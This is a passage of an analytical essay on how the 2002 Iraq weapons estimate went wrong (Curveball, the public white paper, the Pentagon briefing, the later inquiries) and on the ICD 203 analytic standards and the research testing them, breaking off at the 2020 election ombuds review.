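Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. From 2000 he told German intelligence officers that he had helped to build mobile factories for biological weapons. The Germans passed on his accounts but refused to let the Americans question him. He spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans translated his words into German, and American defence officers translated the German into English. The Senate Intelligence Committee received 112 reports from these interviews.

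Curveball's story changed the American position. In 2000 the agencies had written that Iraq could make biological agents in mobile plants, but in 2002 they wrote that it had the plants. A CIA analyst called the mobile-plant reports the "big factor" in the change. A State Department analyst said that without Curveball, the agencies could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for such plants and was trying to buy parts.

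The estimate described Curveball as credible and attributed his claim about mobile factories to multiple sources, but the other sources added little. One was an Iraqi major introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown. The major had described mobile laboratories, not factories. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that his information was unreliable and in some instances "pure fabrication", but the estimate still cited him. Analysts also found the buildings Curveball had described when they checked satellite images, and they took this as confirmation, although the images showed no sign of the mobile factories.

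Only one American official, a Defense Department specialist working at the CIA, met Curveball before the war. When they met in May 2000, Curveball had a terrible hangover and seemed as if he might be an alcoholic. The specialist later learned that the Germans were having trouble handling Curveball and were trying to find out whether he was who he claimed to be. The specialist repeatedly told CIA colleagues about his doubts, but the State Department's biological weapons analyst never heard about the drinking. According to the Silberman-Robb commission, a foreign intelligence officer warned a CIA division chief in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief said he passed the warning on, but Tenet and his deputy said they did not remember hearing it.

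In early February 2003 the specialist read a draft of Secretary of State Colin Powell's upcoming speech to the UN Security Council. On 4 February he wrote to the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraqi task force, questioning all four sources for the mobile plants. The deputy chief invited him to talk it over but wrote that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said" and that the "Powers That Be" probably weren't very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. Nobody warned Powell, who gave the speech the next day. Curveball admitted to The Guardian in 2011 that he had made the story up.

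The deputy chief later said he knew about the coming war only from the newspapers, nobody had pressured him, and he was trying to calm a friend whose doubts were already well known. This may all be true, and it is close to what Pillar describes. An official who had received no improper instruction treated a serious warning as pointless because he thought he knew what the government would do. The policy does not explain why American analysts had trusted Curveball since 2000, but it helps explain why a late warning did not stop Powell from relying on him.

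### The public white paper

On 4 October 2002, three days after the estimate, Tenet released the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), a white paper for the public. The National Security Council's Deputies Committee, a group of officials just below cabinet rank, had requested the paper. Work on it began in May, four months before any senator requested an estimate. In the autumn the National Intelligence Council gave the unfinished paper new key judgments from the secret estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two versions line by line.

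| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge that" all key aspects are active | All key aspects are active |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tons, though "we have little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Nuclear programme | Most agencies think Iraq is rebuilding it; the State Department's bureau finds the evidence inadequate | "Most analysts" think Iraq is rebuilding it; no account of the dissent |
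| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department, by name, thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" unnamed specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Probably for germ warfare; Air Force intelligence thinks mainly for reconnaissance | "Most analysts" think probably for germ warfare; no account of the dissent |

Readers of the public version could not tell that the Energy Department and the Air Force, the government's leading experts on centrifuges and drones respectively, disagreed with the majority. The public version also left out the list of confidence levels and the admission in the key judgments that "we lack specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes. Its body attributed the gaps to Iraq's "vigorous concealment efforts". Its key judgments added that Iraq could deliver germ weapons "potentially against the U.S. Homeland".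 In the secret version, the agencies thought such an attack likely only if Saddam feared for his regime's survival, or possibly for revenge.

Council officials gave innocent reasons for most of this. The officer in charge of the white paper said he avoided "we" as a matter of style, since he didn't know whether the paper would appear under the agencies' name or the whole government's. Officials also said they left out disagreements between agencies because Iraq might learn which cover stories sounded plausible. The style argument is weak, because a similar white paper from 1998 used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". The concern about cover stories is more serious, but Iraq had already told inspectors that its earlier tubes were for rockets, and the white paper disclosed that some specialists believed the new ones were for conventional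 weapons. The omission therefore hid only which agency disagreed, which American readers needed to know.

Paul Pillar, who covered the Near East for the council from 2000 to 2005, supervised the paper. He later told the television programme Frontline that its purpose was to strengthen the public case for war, and that he regretted his part in it. His account of politicization therefore comes partly from his own experience, but he also has a reason to blame the policymakers for the paper.

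### The Pentagon's own briefing

Some Pentagon officials thought the agencies were too cautious about Iraq's links to al-Qaida. After the September 11 attacks, the office of Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defence for policy, set up a small team called the Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group. Two naval reserve intelligence officers staffed it from early 2002, and an analyst on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency worked alongside them. They read raw reports as well as finished analysis and drew their own conclusions.

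The visiting analyst reviewed a CIA paper from June 2002 on Iraq and al-Qaida. The CIA's head of analysis had asked the analysts writing it to stretch the evidence as far as they could, but the visiting analyst thought they were still too hesitant. She recommended reading the paper only for its facts, because the "CIA's interpretation ought to be ignored". Feith sent her critique to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. A special assistant to Rumsfeld's deputy then made slides, which the visiting analyst and one of the reservists presented to Rumsfeld in August. The slides listed an alleged meeting in Prague between a September 11 hijacker and an Iraqi intelligence officer as a "known" contact. One slide included the accusation that the agencies were demanding courtroom standards of proof.

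The Pentagon team briefed Tenet on 15 August and left out the slide that criticised the agencies. Tenet told the committee that he "didn't think much of it", but he delayed a CIA paper on the same subject so that his analysts could meet the team. There, the analysts invited the visiting analyst to write footnotes recording her disagreements. She refused because she was working for a policy office, not as an intelligence analyst. On 16 September the team briefed the deputy national security adviser and the vice president's chief of staff, and this time included the slide.

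Officials are entitled to question the CIA and to hire people who read raw reports. But the team erred by giving senior officials an intelligence judgment without letting the agencies answer its criticism in front of them. It could have recorded a dissent but did not. In 2007, the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the office's work had been legal but inappropriate, because it had presented alternative intelligence assessments to senior officials without clearly showing where they differed from the agencies' consensus.

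### What the inquiries asked

The Senate committee had good access to the analysts' evidence but much less to the White House's. Its staff interviewed more than 200 people and received tens of thousands of pages, but the White House withheld the daily intelligence briefs written for the president, and Tenet refused to hand over successive drafts of the biological weapons section. The senators investigated pressure mainly by asking analysts about it. They found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce or pressure analysts into changing their judgments on Iraq's weapons. Cheney had visited the CIA between five and eight times in about 17 months, and the senators found no evidence that these visits were meant to apply pressure.

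The interviews are less reassuring than those conclusions. The CIA's head of analysis said policymakers repeatedly returned to some issues, which an analyst might take as "a reluctance to accept the answer they were given". She added that the repetition concerned terrorism, not weapons, and that it changed nobody's assessment. Richard Kerr, a former senior CIA official who reviewed the record for Tenet, said some people had complained to his team about repeated questions. He would not name them, and he too thought nobody had changed a judgment. A defence analyst said his colleagues generally understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilians would welcome, but he could give no example of an assessment that had been changed. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Committee to release critical Iraq investigation* quoted a Democratic aide who said some analysts had told the committee they felt a need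 to stress one piece of evidence over another.

One analyst said at a hearing that he had been pressured, but his case concerned Cuba. He had objected to the wording of a speech by John Bolton, then an under secretary of state. Bolton berated him and, six months later, asked for him to be removed from his job. The analyst did not change his assessment, and his supervisors kept him in the job but told him to limit his contact with Bolton's office.

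The senators approved the report unanimously but disagreed about what it showed. When the report was released, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, the senior Democrat, John Rockefeller, complained that it did not fully explain the "environment of intense pressure" in which analysts had worked. The Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, replied that he saw no evidence of undue pressure on any analyst. The committee had also put off the question of how officials used the intelligence, and did not answer it until after the next two elections.

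In June 2008, the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the administration's main speeches with the intelligence available at the time. It found that intelligence had generally supported the statements about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although officials had often left out disagreements and uncertainties. Intelligence had not supported claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaida. The committee approved the report 10 to 5, with two Republicans joining the Democrats. Because the report examined the honesty of public statements, it could not settle whether those statements had influenced the analysts.

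President George W. Bush set up the Silberman-Robb commission in 2004 to examine the agencies' performance. It reviewed some daily briefs that the Senate had not seen and found them more alarmist than the estimate. Its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used intelligence. The commission blamed the intelligence failure on poor collection and analysis. It found that analysts had not changed any judgment under political pressure, but acknowledged that they had worked in a climate that discouraged questioning the conventional wisdom.

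The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) argued that the commission's own evidence contradicted its conclusion. In late 2003 a CIA analyst pressed the agency to admit that Curveball had lied. Managers worried about how this would look to the agency's leaders and "downtown", meaning the White House. The analyst's office director accused him of bias and of "making waves", and he had to leave the CIA's weapons analysis centre. A second analyst, who wanted to reassess the claims about chemical weapons, also lost his place there. The commission blamed bad management and the Carnegie Endowment blamed politics. It was plainly both, but it happened after the invasion, so it cannot explain the estimate.

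In Britain, Tony Blair's government had published its own dossier on Iraqi weapons in September 2002. In 2004 a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence in private, with access to secret reports and assessments. It found no deliberate distortion and no sign that policy concerns had skewed the assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee, Britain's senior analytical body. But it also concluded that the dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear and had left out warnings about how thin the evidence was.

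Sir John Chilcot's inquiry had a much wider remit, covering British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009. It read cabinet papers and Blair's private notes to Bush, heard more than 150 witnesses, and reported in 2016. Chilcot found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but he concluded that the government had described the threat with unjustified certainty. He also found that neither the intelligence committee nor the policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

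All these inquiries looked for things an analyst could report or a document could show, such as an order, a threat or a rewritten judgment. On Iraq's weapons they found none. Panels in two countries, some with very good access, agreed on this, which is strong evidence that direct manipulation did not produce the estimate. It is weaker evidence against indirect pressure, which analysts may not notice or want to admit. Pillar made this criticism in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006, writing that asking analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms would catch "only the crudest attempts at politicization".

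### Pressure or untested assumptions

In Pillar's account, analysts felt pressure before the war because they knew the administration had settled on a policy, would welcome reports supporting it, and would question reports that didn't. The administration's repeated requests for more on Iraq and al-Qaida used up analysts' time and created the impression that there must be something to find. Rovner puts more weight on the certainty that officials had already promised in their speeches. He also thinks the pressure discouraged the agencies from reassessing their conclusions when UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles.

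The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure for years, thinks most of the error would have happened without any political pressure. Saddam had built and used weapons of mass destruction and lied about them. He obstructed inspectors even though sanctions were costing him billions of dollars. The simplest explanation was that he still had something to hide. Jervis thinks analysts found this so plausible that they stopped testing it and interpreted each new report to fit it. In his view, better work would have made the estimate less certain, but probably would not have led the agencies to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

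The rules of the UN inspections strengthened this assumption. In 1991 the Security Council had ordered Iraq to declare its weapons and destroy them under supervision, so Iraq had to prove that they were gone. That rule made sense for deciding whether to lift sanctions, but analysts also applied it to the question of whether the weapons still existed. In its white paper, the CIA complained that Iraq had given "no credible proof" of complete destruction and wrote that gaps in Iraq's accounts strongly suggested a hidden chemical stockpile. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of it. The gaps were poor evidence either way, because they would have existed whether or not any weapons remained.

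The timing supports Jervis on the basic belief, since American analysts trusted Curveball under President Clinton and the CIA reached its view of the tubes well before the push for war. The change in wording during 2002 fits the pressure argument better. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) judged that this shift "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies unduly. New information had arrived since 2000, mostly about the tubes and the mobile plants, so some change was to be expected. The loss of so much of the remaining doubt at the same time is harder to explain without pressure. Cheney had announced his certainty before the estimate existed, so it is unclear, as Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* points out, how far the estimate shaped the administration's own views.

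Jervis uses the question of Iraq's ties to al-Qaida to test whether political pressure changed analysts' judgments. Pressure was heaviest on that question, with repeated requests and a rival Pentagon briefing, yet the CIA never endorsed an operational alliance, which shows that analysts could resist. But most of them doubted what the administration wanted to hear about al-Qaida, whereas they already believed what it wanted to hear about weapons. Pressure is much more likely to succeed when it pushes people towards a conclusion they already favour, and an analyst in that position may not feel it. The al-Qaida case therefore cannot show that pressure had no effect on the weapons judgments.

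The best evidence for Jervis comes from France and Germany. Both governments opposed the war and had no wish to help Bush make his case, yet their intelligence services also believed that Iraq probably had some banned weapons. American political pressure cannot explain that. But their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the services were sharing sources. The Germans were interviewing Curveball. The Senate Intelligence Committee reports that France had based its initial belief that Iraq tried to buy uranium from Niger on the same forged documents that the Americans had given to inspectors. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, recalled that the French president, Jacques Chirac, doubted his own service's view and said that intelligence services sometimes "intoxicate each other".

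Foreign agreement was also weakest on the American estimate's most alarming claims. The British dossier acknowledged that there was "no definitive intelligence" that the tubes were for a nuclear programme, and the international nuclear inspectors rejected the idea altogether. The foreign services' assessments make it very likely that the American agencies would have suspected Iraq of having chemical and biological weapons under any president. They do not show that the agencies would have been so certain, or that so many of their doubts would have been left out of the public version.

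### What protection could and could not have prevented

Protecting analysts from policymakers would have helped most after the analysts had reached their judgments. A rule requiring any public version to keep the original's qualifiers and named dissents would have exposed the split over the aluminum tubes before Congress voted. A rule requiring rival assessments to go to the agencies for a written reply would have let Tenet's analysts answer the Pentagon's slides. Protection would also have helped in December 2002, when the CIA sent the White House a "U.S. analysis" of Iraq's weapons declaration that left out the known dissents on the tubes and African uranium. State Department analysts had not seen the draft, and when they complained, the CIA left their views out of the follow-up talking points as well. An independent official with the power to hold back the paper could have quickly corrected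 these omissions.

Protection might also have helped the specialist who doubted Curveball, if he could have taken his warning to someone outside the task force. It would certainly have helped the two analysts who had to leave the weapons centre in 2003. And if the agencies had been required to review the estimate once inspectors returned to Iraq, analysts could have reopened the question without seeming to challenge the president.

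None of this would have corrected the figure for the thickness of Zippe's rotors or ensured that the Army's analyst knew about the Medusa rocket. It would not have given the Americans access to Curveball or made them read the warning about the Iraqi major. Preventing those failures required people who would check measurements, trace each claim to its source and show their work to colleagues who disagreed. The CIA kept its tube reports from other agencies' analysts for its own reasons, and separating the agency from the White House would not have ended that secrecy.

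Independence also would not have made analysts question a belief that almost everyone shared. The State Department's bureau was the most sceptical agency on the nuclear question, and its former office director said it had felt protected from politics, but it did not dissent from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The agencies needed to assign someone to argue that Iraq had disarmed and to work out what the evidence would look like if it had. They had formal procedures for challenging assumptions this way, but the Senate committee found that they did not use them.

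## The analytic standards written after Iraq and the tests of them, 2004 to 2024

The Senate committee reported on the Iraq failure in July 2004, and in December Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, largely in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Act moved oversight of the other intelligence agencies from the head of the CIA to a new Director of National Intelligence, with a separate office (ODNI). It also contained three short sections on the quality and honesty of analysis, which the director expanded into the directive ICD 203 in 2007. Researchers have since tested how consistently people apply the directive and how well readers understand the language it prescribes, but they have done much less to test whether it protects analysts from pressure.

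### What the 2004 Act requires

Section 1019 of the Act requires the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and sound in its tradecraft (working methods). This person may oversee analysis in general but may not work on any particular report. The job includes regularly reviewing finished reports to check whether the writers described their sources properly, acknowledged uncertainty and distinguished evidence from assumptions.

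Section 1017 of the Act covers alternative analysis, also called red-team analysis, in which someone challenges the accepted conclusion. In 2002 the agencies had procedures for this but did not use them. The Act requires the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct this analysis, but only "as appropriate", which makes it easy to decide that a particular estimate doesn't need it.

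Under section 1020, ODNI must have an official who hears its analysts' complaints of politicization or bias. This official, now called the analytic ombuds, can advise analysts, arbitrate disputes, make recommendations and open inquiries. The Act gives the ombuds no power to change a report or stop its release. The CIA had created its own ombudsman for politicization in 1992, so its analysts already had an official to complain to when they were writing about Iraq.

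Congress has since reduced its oversight of the reviews. The Act originally required an annual report to the intelligence committees on what the reviewers had found. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2004), Congress replaced the report with a briefing in 2019, then dropped the briefing in December 2025 and added a requirement to survey analysts about objectivity every year. A briefing is less useful than a report to anyone who later wants to check what Congress knew.

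### The standards in ICD 203

In January 2015 the director issued a new edition of ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which is still in force. It added a probability scale, a rule for keeping likelihood separate from confidence, and a standard on charts and maps. Two later amendments did not change the standards. One strengthened the ombuds's independence and put the ombuds at the head of a network of similar officials across the agencies. The other requires annual training for analysts. On its website, the U.S. Intelligence Community dates the latest revision to June 2023, which fits the training amendment because a December 2022 law had given the agencies 180 days to set up such training.

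All analysis must meet five standards. It must be objective, which means analysts should be aware of their assumptions, consider contrary information and not cling to earlier judgments when new evidence arrives. It must be independent of political considerations. It must reach readers in time to act on it, draw on all the relevant intelligence available, and follow nine further standards of tradecraft.

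The wording on political independence has become stricter. The 2007 edition barred analysts from distorting assessments "with the intent of supporting or advocating a particular policy", as quoted in FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. Under the 2015 edition, "the force of preference for a particular policy" must not influence a judgment, even unintentionally. The newer wording covers the unspoken pressure that Pillar describes, but a reviewer who sees only the finished text will rarely be able to detect that pressure.

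Most of the nine tradecraft standards address something that went wrong in 2002. Analysts must describe how good their sources and methods are, including a source's access, motives and possible bias, which would have made it harder to call Curveball credible without further explanation. They must explain how uncertain their main judgments are and why, and separate evidence from assumptions and judgments. They must state any assumption an argument depends on, such as the belief that Saddam would obstruct inspectors only if he had something to hide, and explain what follows if it is wrong. They must also assess plausible alternative explanations and identify signs that would make one of them more likely.

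Analysts must make their reports relevant to the reader's concerns and argue clearly from the evidence, acknowledging important information that points the other way. They must explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones and draw attention to significant disagreements between agencies. In 2002 this would have meant explaining why the judgment had changed from Iraq possibly having biological weapons to Iraq having them. Analysts should make the most accurate judgments they can, without avoiding hard questions for fear of being wrong. They should also use charts, maps or other visuals where these help.

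ODNI tells agencies to apply these rules in a way that suits the purpose, sources and deadline of each report, so the drafters of an estimate written in three weeks could still cite lack of time as an excuse.

The agencies' November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme came five months after the first edition of ICD 203 and was clearly a better document than the Iraq estimate. The declassified key judgments came with an explanation of the probability words and confidence levels, and a table comparing the new judgments with those of 2005. The agencies had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme, and the public version included their reservation. The estimate still became a political issue. Critics accused its authors of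 trying to prevent a war with Iran, and President Bush later wrote that it had tied his hands on the military side.

### Likelihood and confidence

Since 2015, analysts who express a likelihood in words have had to choose from two matching sets of terms. Each term stands for a range of probabilities.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
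| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

ODNI strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets of terms, since a reader might think that "likely" and "probable" mean different things. Analysts who mix them must add a note saying that corresponding terms mean the same thing. The scale excludes 0% and 100%, so it has no term for complete certainty.

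Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can have high confidence that the chance of heads is roughly even. Someone who has heard from one unreliable informant that a coup is coming may think it likely but have low confidence in that judgment. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" sounds like a prediction that the attack will almost certainly happen.

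### Who can enforce the rules and who can change them

| Rule | Who enforces it | Who can rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's duties on reviews, alternative analysis and complaints | The Director of National Intelligence, with oversight from Congress | Congress |
| The five standards, the nine tradecraft standards and the probability scale | Agency heads and ODNI's deputy director for mission integration | The director |
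| Reviews of finished reports | The same deputy director across all agencies; agency heads within their own | Congress for the basic duty; the director for the method |
| Complaints by analysts | An official in each agency, then the ODNI ombuds, who can only recommend | Congress for the basic duty; the director for the procedure |
| The CIA ombudsman's duties | The ombudsman, who reports to the intelligence committees | Congress |

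A director could rewrite nearly all of ICD 203 without Congress's approval. The duties in the Act would remain, but they are so general that a much weaker directive could satisfy them. ICD 203 also sets no penalty for breaking it. In practice, an agency head decides what happens to a report that falls short of the standards. Agency heads can also cite the standards as a reason to withdraw a report, and this use became contentious after 2024.

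The ODNI ombuds has some independence. The ombuds must be a senior executive, cannot hold another post in the office and must keep complaints confidential unless they reveal serious misconduct. But the ombuds reports to the deputy director for mission integration, who is also responsible for applying the standards. Analysts at other agencies must normally exhaust their own agency's procedures first, which could easily delay an urgent complaint by weeks. They can go straight to the ombuds if they believe those procedures would not keep the complaint confidential.

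Congress gave the CIA's ombudsman stronger duties in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity*, the ombudsman must investigate complaints, decide whether politicization or bias occurred and recommend a remedy. The ombudsman must also monitor subjects where the risk of politicization is high, to ensure that any change in the agency's position comes from proper analysis. The committees receive quarterly reports on this monitoring and annual reports on complaints and a staff survey. This goes further than the ODNI arrangement because the ombudsman must look for politicization without waiting for an analyst to complain.

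ICD 203 applies to the agencies' analytic products, so an official who exaggerates an estimate in public breaks none of its nine tradecraft standards. The directive would now cover the CIA's 2002 white paper, which left out dissents and confidence levels, but not Cheney's speech to the veterans.

### Whether reviewers agree

ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished reports from across the agencies each year. Its reviewers rate each report poor, fair, good or excellent on nearly all of the tradecraft standards. The ratings are of little use if they depend on who the reviewer is.

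Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, tested this at the University of Melbourne. They hired fifteen people who had experience marking essays and who had a humanities PhD or master's degree or were studying for a PhD. After a two-hour training session, all fifteen marked the same 64 reports over four working days, without discussing them. The reports were answers to four invented intelligence problems, each with all the information needed to solve it. The researchers left out the standard on explaining changes from earlier judgments because the problems had no earlier judgments.

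They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor and 0.60 to 0.74 counts as good. A single rater's marks scored 0.37. Averaging the marks of two raters raised the score to 0.50, three to 0.61, six to 0.77, and all fifteen to 0.90. The score for three raters, just inside the good range, is an average over every possible trio. The interval around it ran from 0.42 to 0.80, so some trios were much less consistent than others.

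Much of the disagreement came from the standard on visual material. Without it, the figure for three raters rose to 0.76, almost as much of an improvement as doubling the number of raters. The descriptions of the marks also caused some disagreement. Raters complained that they could not tell "fair" from "good", and that a report could earn marks for putting its assumptions under a separate heading even if it handled them badly, which they called box-ticking. Some felt that they had to give a lower mark to a writer who tried to explain a probability and got it slightly wrong than to one who offered no explanation.

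Real intelligence reports are harder to judge than these, because the evidence is incomplete and a reviewer may not know what the writer left out. But ODNI's reviewers have more practice, and they are supposed to work in teams, with two agreeing on a rating and a third checking it. The Melbourne result supports that arrangement and would apply equally to an AI evaluator that borrowed the standards. It gives little reason to trust any single reviewer's verdict, including that of an agency head who announces that a report fails to meet the standards.

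Tim van Gelder, who worked on the same Melbourne project, has raised the harder question of whether the scale measures good analysis at all. Researchers would normally compare the ratings with an independent measure of quality, but nobody has one. His group instead compared ratings from the scale with assessments its own members made using a different method. The two broadly agreed, although this may only mean that academics who study reasoning share the directive's idea of a well-argued report.

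Van Gelder also points out that the standards overlap. Much intelligence analysis consists of finding the best explanation for the evidence, so an analyst cannot argue well without considering alternatives, yet the scale marks argument and alternatives separately. If the marks were added up, a report with terrible logic could make up the loss elsewhere, for example with good charts. He does not know whether ODNI calculates total scores. If it does, he would prefer that no report be rated excellent overall unless its reasoning is excellent.

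The scale is weakest on accuracy. Reviewers usually cannot know whether a forecast will come true, so they rate how clearly and firmly the writer stated it, as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". The judgment that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" was clear but wrong. In the Melbourne data, marks on this standard also correlated only weakly (0.19) with marks on the others.

### How readers understand probability words

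In 1951, Sherman Kent discovered that people understood the same probability words differently. His office had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

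A fixed scale solves this only if readers know it. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms in an online experiment with 924 people. When participants read statements containing only the words, such as "very unlikely", their interpretations matched the official range 32% of the time on average. Putting the range in brackets immediately after the words raised this to 66%, the best result in the experiment and a large gain for a few extra characters. Letting people click through to the table, or see the numbers by moving the mouse over the words, did not help much. ICD 203 prescribes the words but does not require analysts to print the numbers.

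Analysts may not use the scale much. A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments reports in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage used it. The writer thinks the scale's seven bands demand more precision than anyone can manage when forecasting human behaviour, and proposes four broader ones. The claim about usage is one person's recollection, and the agencies may apply the scale more carefully in formal estimates than in daily reports.

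There is good evidence against broader bands. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 exact percentage forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match coarser verbal scales. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, even with the seven categories of ICD 203, so rounding evidently removed useful information. The participants were volunteers answering well-defined questions, and the loss may be smaller when analysts answer vaguer ones, but four bands would probably lose more accuracy than seven. Printing the analyst's own number beside the word would avoid the choice between them.

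### The trouble with confidence levels

In 2019 researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains the agencies' staff, reviewed the history of confidence levels in a paper that ODNI (2024) later released. They found little use of explicit levels before the 2002 Iraq estimate, whose drafters used them without defining them. Congress then made the expression of uncertainty part of the reviews, and the 2007 edition of ICD 203 required analysts to state their confidence in each judgment and explain the basis for it, but it didn't define the levels either.

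The agencies assigned confidence levels in different ways. Most accepted the labels high, moderate and low, and all of them based the label mainly on the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Two agencies with identical evidence could therefore report different levels of confidence, and a policymaker might mistake this for a disagreement about the facts.

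In 2013, after complaints from senior readers, the ODNI official Robert Cardillo ordered analysts working on the President's Daily Brief and at the National Intelligence Council to state likelihood and confidence separately. The 2015 edition of ICD 203 extended the rule to every agency, but the confusion continued. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, and researchers noticed that most reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

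They suspect that the idea itself is part of the problem. Likelihood and confidence are distinct, but both depend on the evidence. The researchers give the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that confidence in this judgment is low. They call this nonsensical, since weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty. Likelihood and confidence can vary independently only in the middle of the likelihood scale, where a judgment of "likely" may rest on a great deal of evidence or very little.

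The paper offers four options: better guidance, a more rigorous definition, a replacement, or no change. It reviews documents and does not count how often each agency used each level or test what readers understood. Even so, twelve years after the first directive, the agencies' own researchers could not say what "moderate confidence" was supposed to mean across the government. A label that vague also helps anyone under pressure, because they can lower "high" to "moderate" without new evidence and leave a critic little to check.

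### Whether analysts' forecasts come true

In the best-known test of intelligence forecasts, David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports against events. The forecasts were very good at separating what would happen from what would not. Senior analysts did better than junior ones, and both groups did better on easier questions.

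The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. The gap was wider on questions that mattered more for policy. Analysts may feel pressure to hedge more when important people are reading, even if nobody asks them to, because a bold mistake hurts them more than a cautious one. Important questions may also differ in other ways, so the study cannot establish the cause.

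These results are encouraging about analysts, but they provide little evidence about ICD 203. The forecasts were Canadian, and the study did not compare analysts who followed the American rules with analysts who didn't. It also measured accuracy over many ordinary forecasts. Analysts with a good average could still make a terrible mistake on a single question with enormous political stakes, like the one the Iraq estimate addressed.

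Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, are more critical of the standards themselves. They argue that agencies based their rules of good practice on the opinions of respected insiders and never properly tested the rules, so some may make analysis worse. For example, a warning against overconfidence could worsen the judgments of analysts who are already too cautious.

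A study that Mandel published with two colleagues in the same year supports their suspicion. Fifty intelligence analysts estimated probabilities in an invented case. Half had just learned a popular technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which the analyst lists all possible explanations and scores each piece of evidence against them. The analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. This shows that an agency can follow the standard on alternatives, and have a table documenting that it did, without gaining any accuracy. The experiment was small and used one artificial task, so it doesn't show that considering alternatives is a bad idea.

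### Evidence on pressure

ODNI sends a confidential survey to thousands of analysts and managers every year, partly to find out whether they have experienced politicization. Its public description of the survey gives no results. Barry Zulauf, the ODNI ombuds from 2018 to 2021, has written that the surveys and reviews show that politicization is rare.

In 2015 analysts at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, complained that their superiors were making the war against Islamic State look more successful than it was. The scandal made one set of survey results public. According to a task force of House Republicans, 40% of the command's analysts who answered that year's survey said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in early 2017. He did not substantiate the most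 serious allegation, that senior officials had falsified intelligence, but he confirmed that many analysts believed their leaders were distorting it.

The survey had correctly identified a workplace in trouble, but it could not establish whether the analysts were right about their superiors' motives. The inspector general took well over a year to establish that. The case also shows why a low average across all the agencies is not very reassuring. Rovner's theory predicts that pressure will concentrate on the few subjects where leaders have made public promises, and most analysts don't work on those.

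The most revealing evidence comes from the 2020 presidential election. The agencies were assessing attempts by Russia, China and other countries to affect the vote, while the Trump administration wanted to stress the threat from China. Analysts complained to their managers about how their work was being handled, almost always without success. They then went to the ombuds in their own agencies, and the ombuds from three agencies brought the matter to Zulauf, the analytic ombudsman for the intelligence community. In late October the Senate Intelligence Committee asked him for an independent review. He compared officials' public statements with the written analysis, interviewed analysts and senior leaders, and reported on 6 January 2021.

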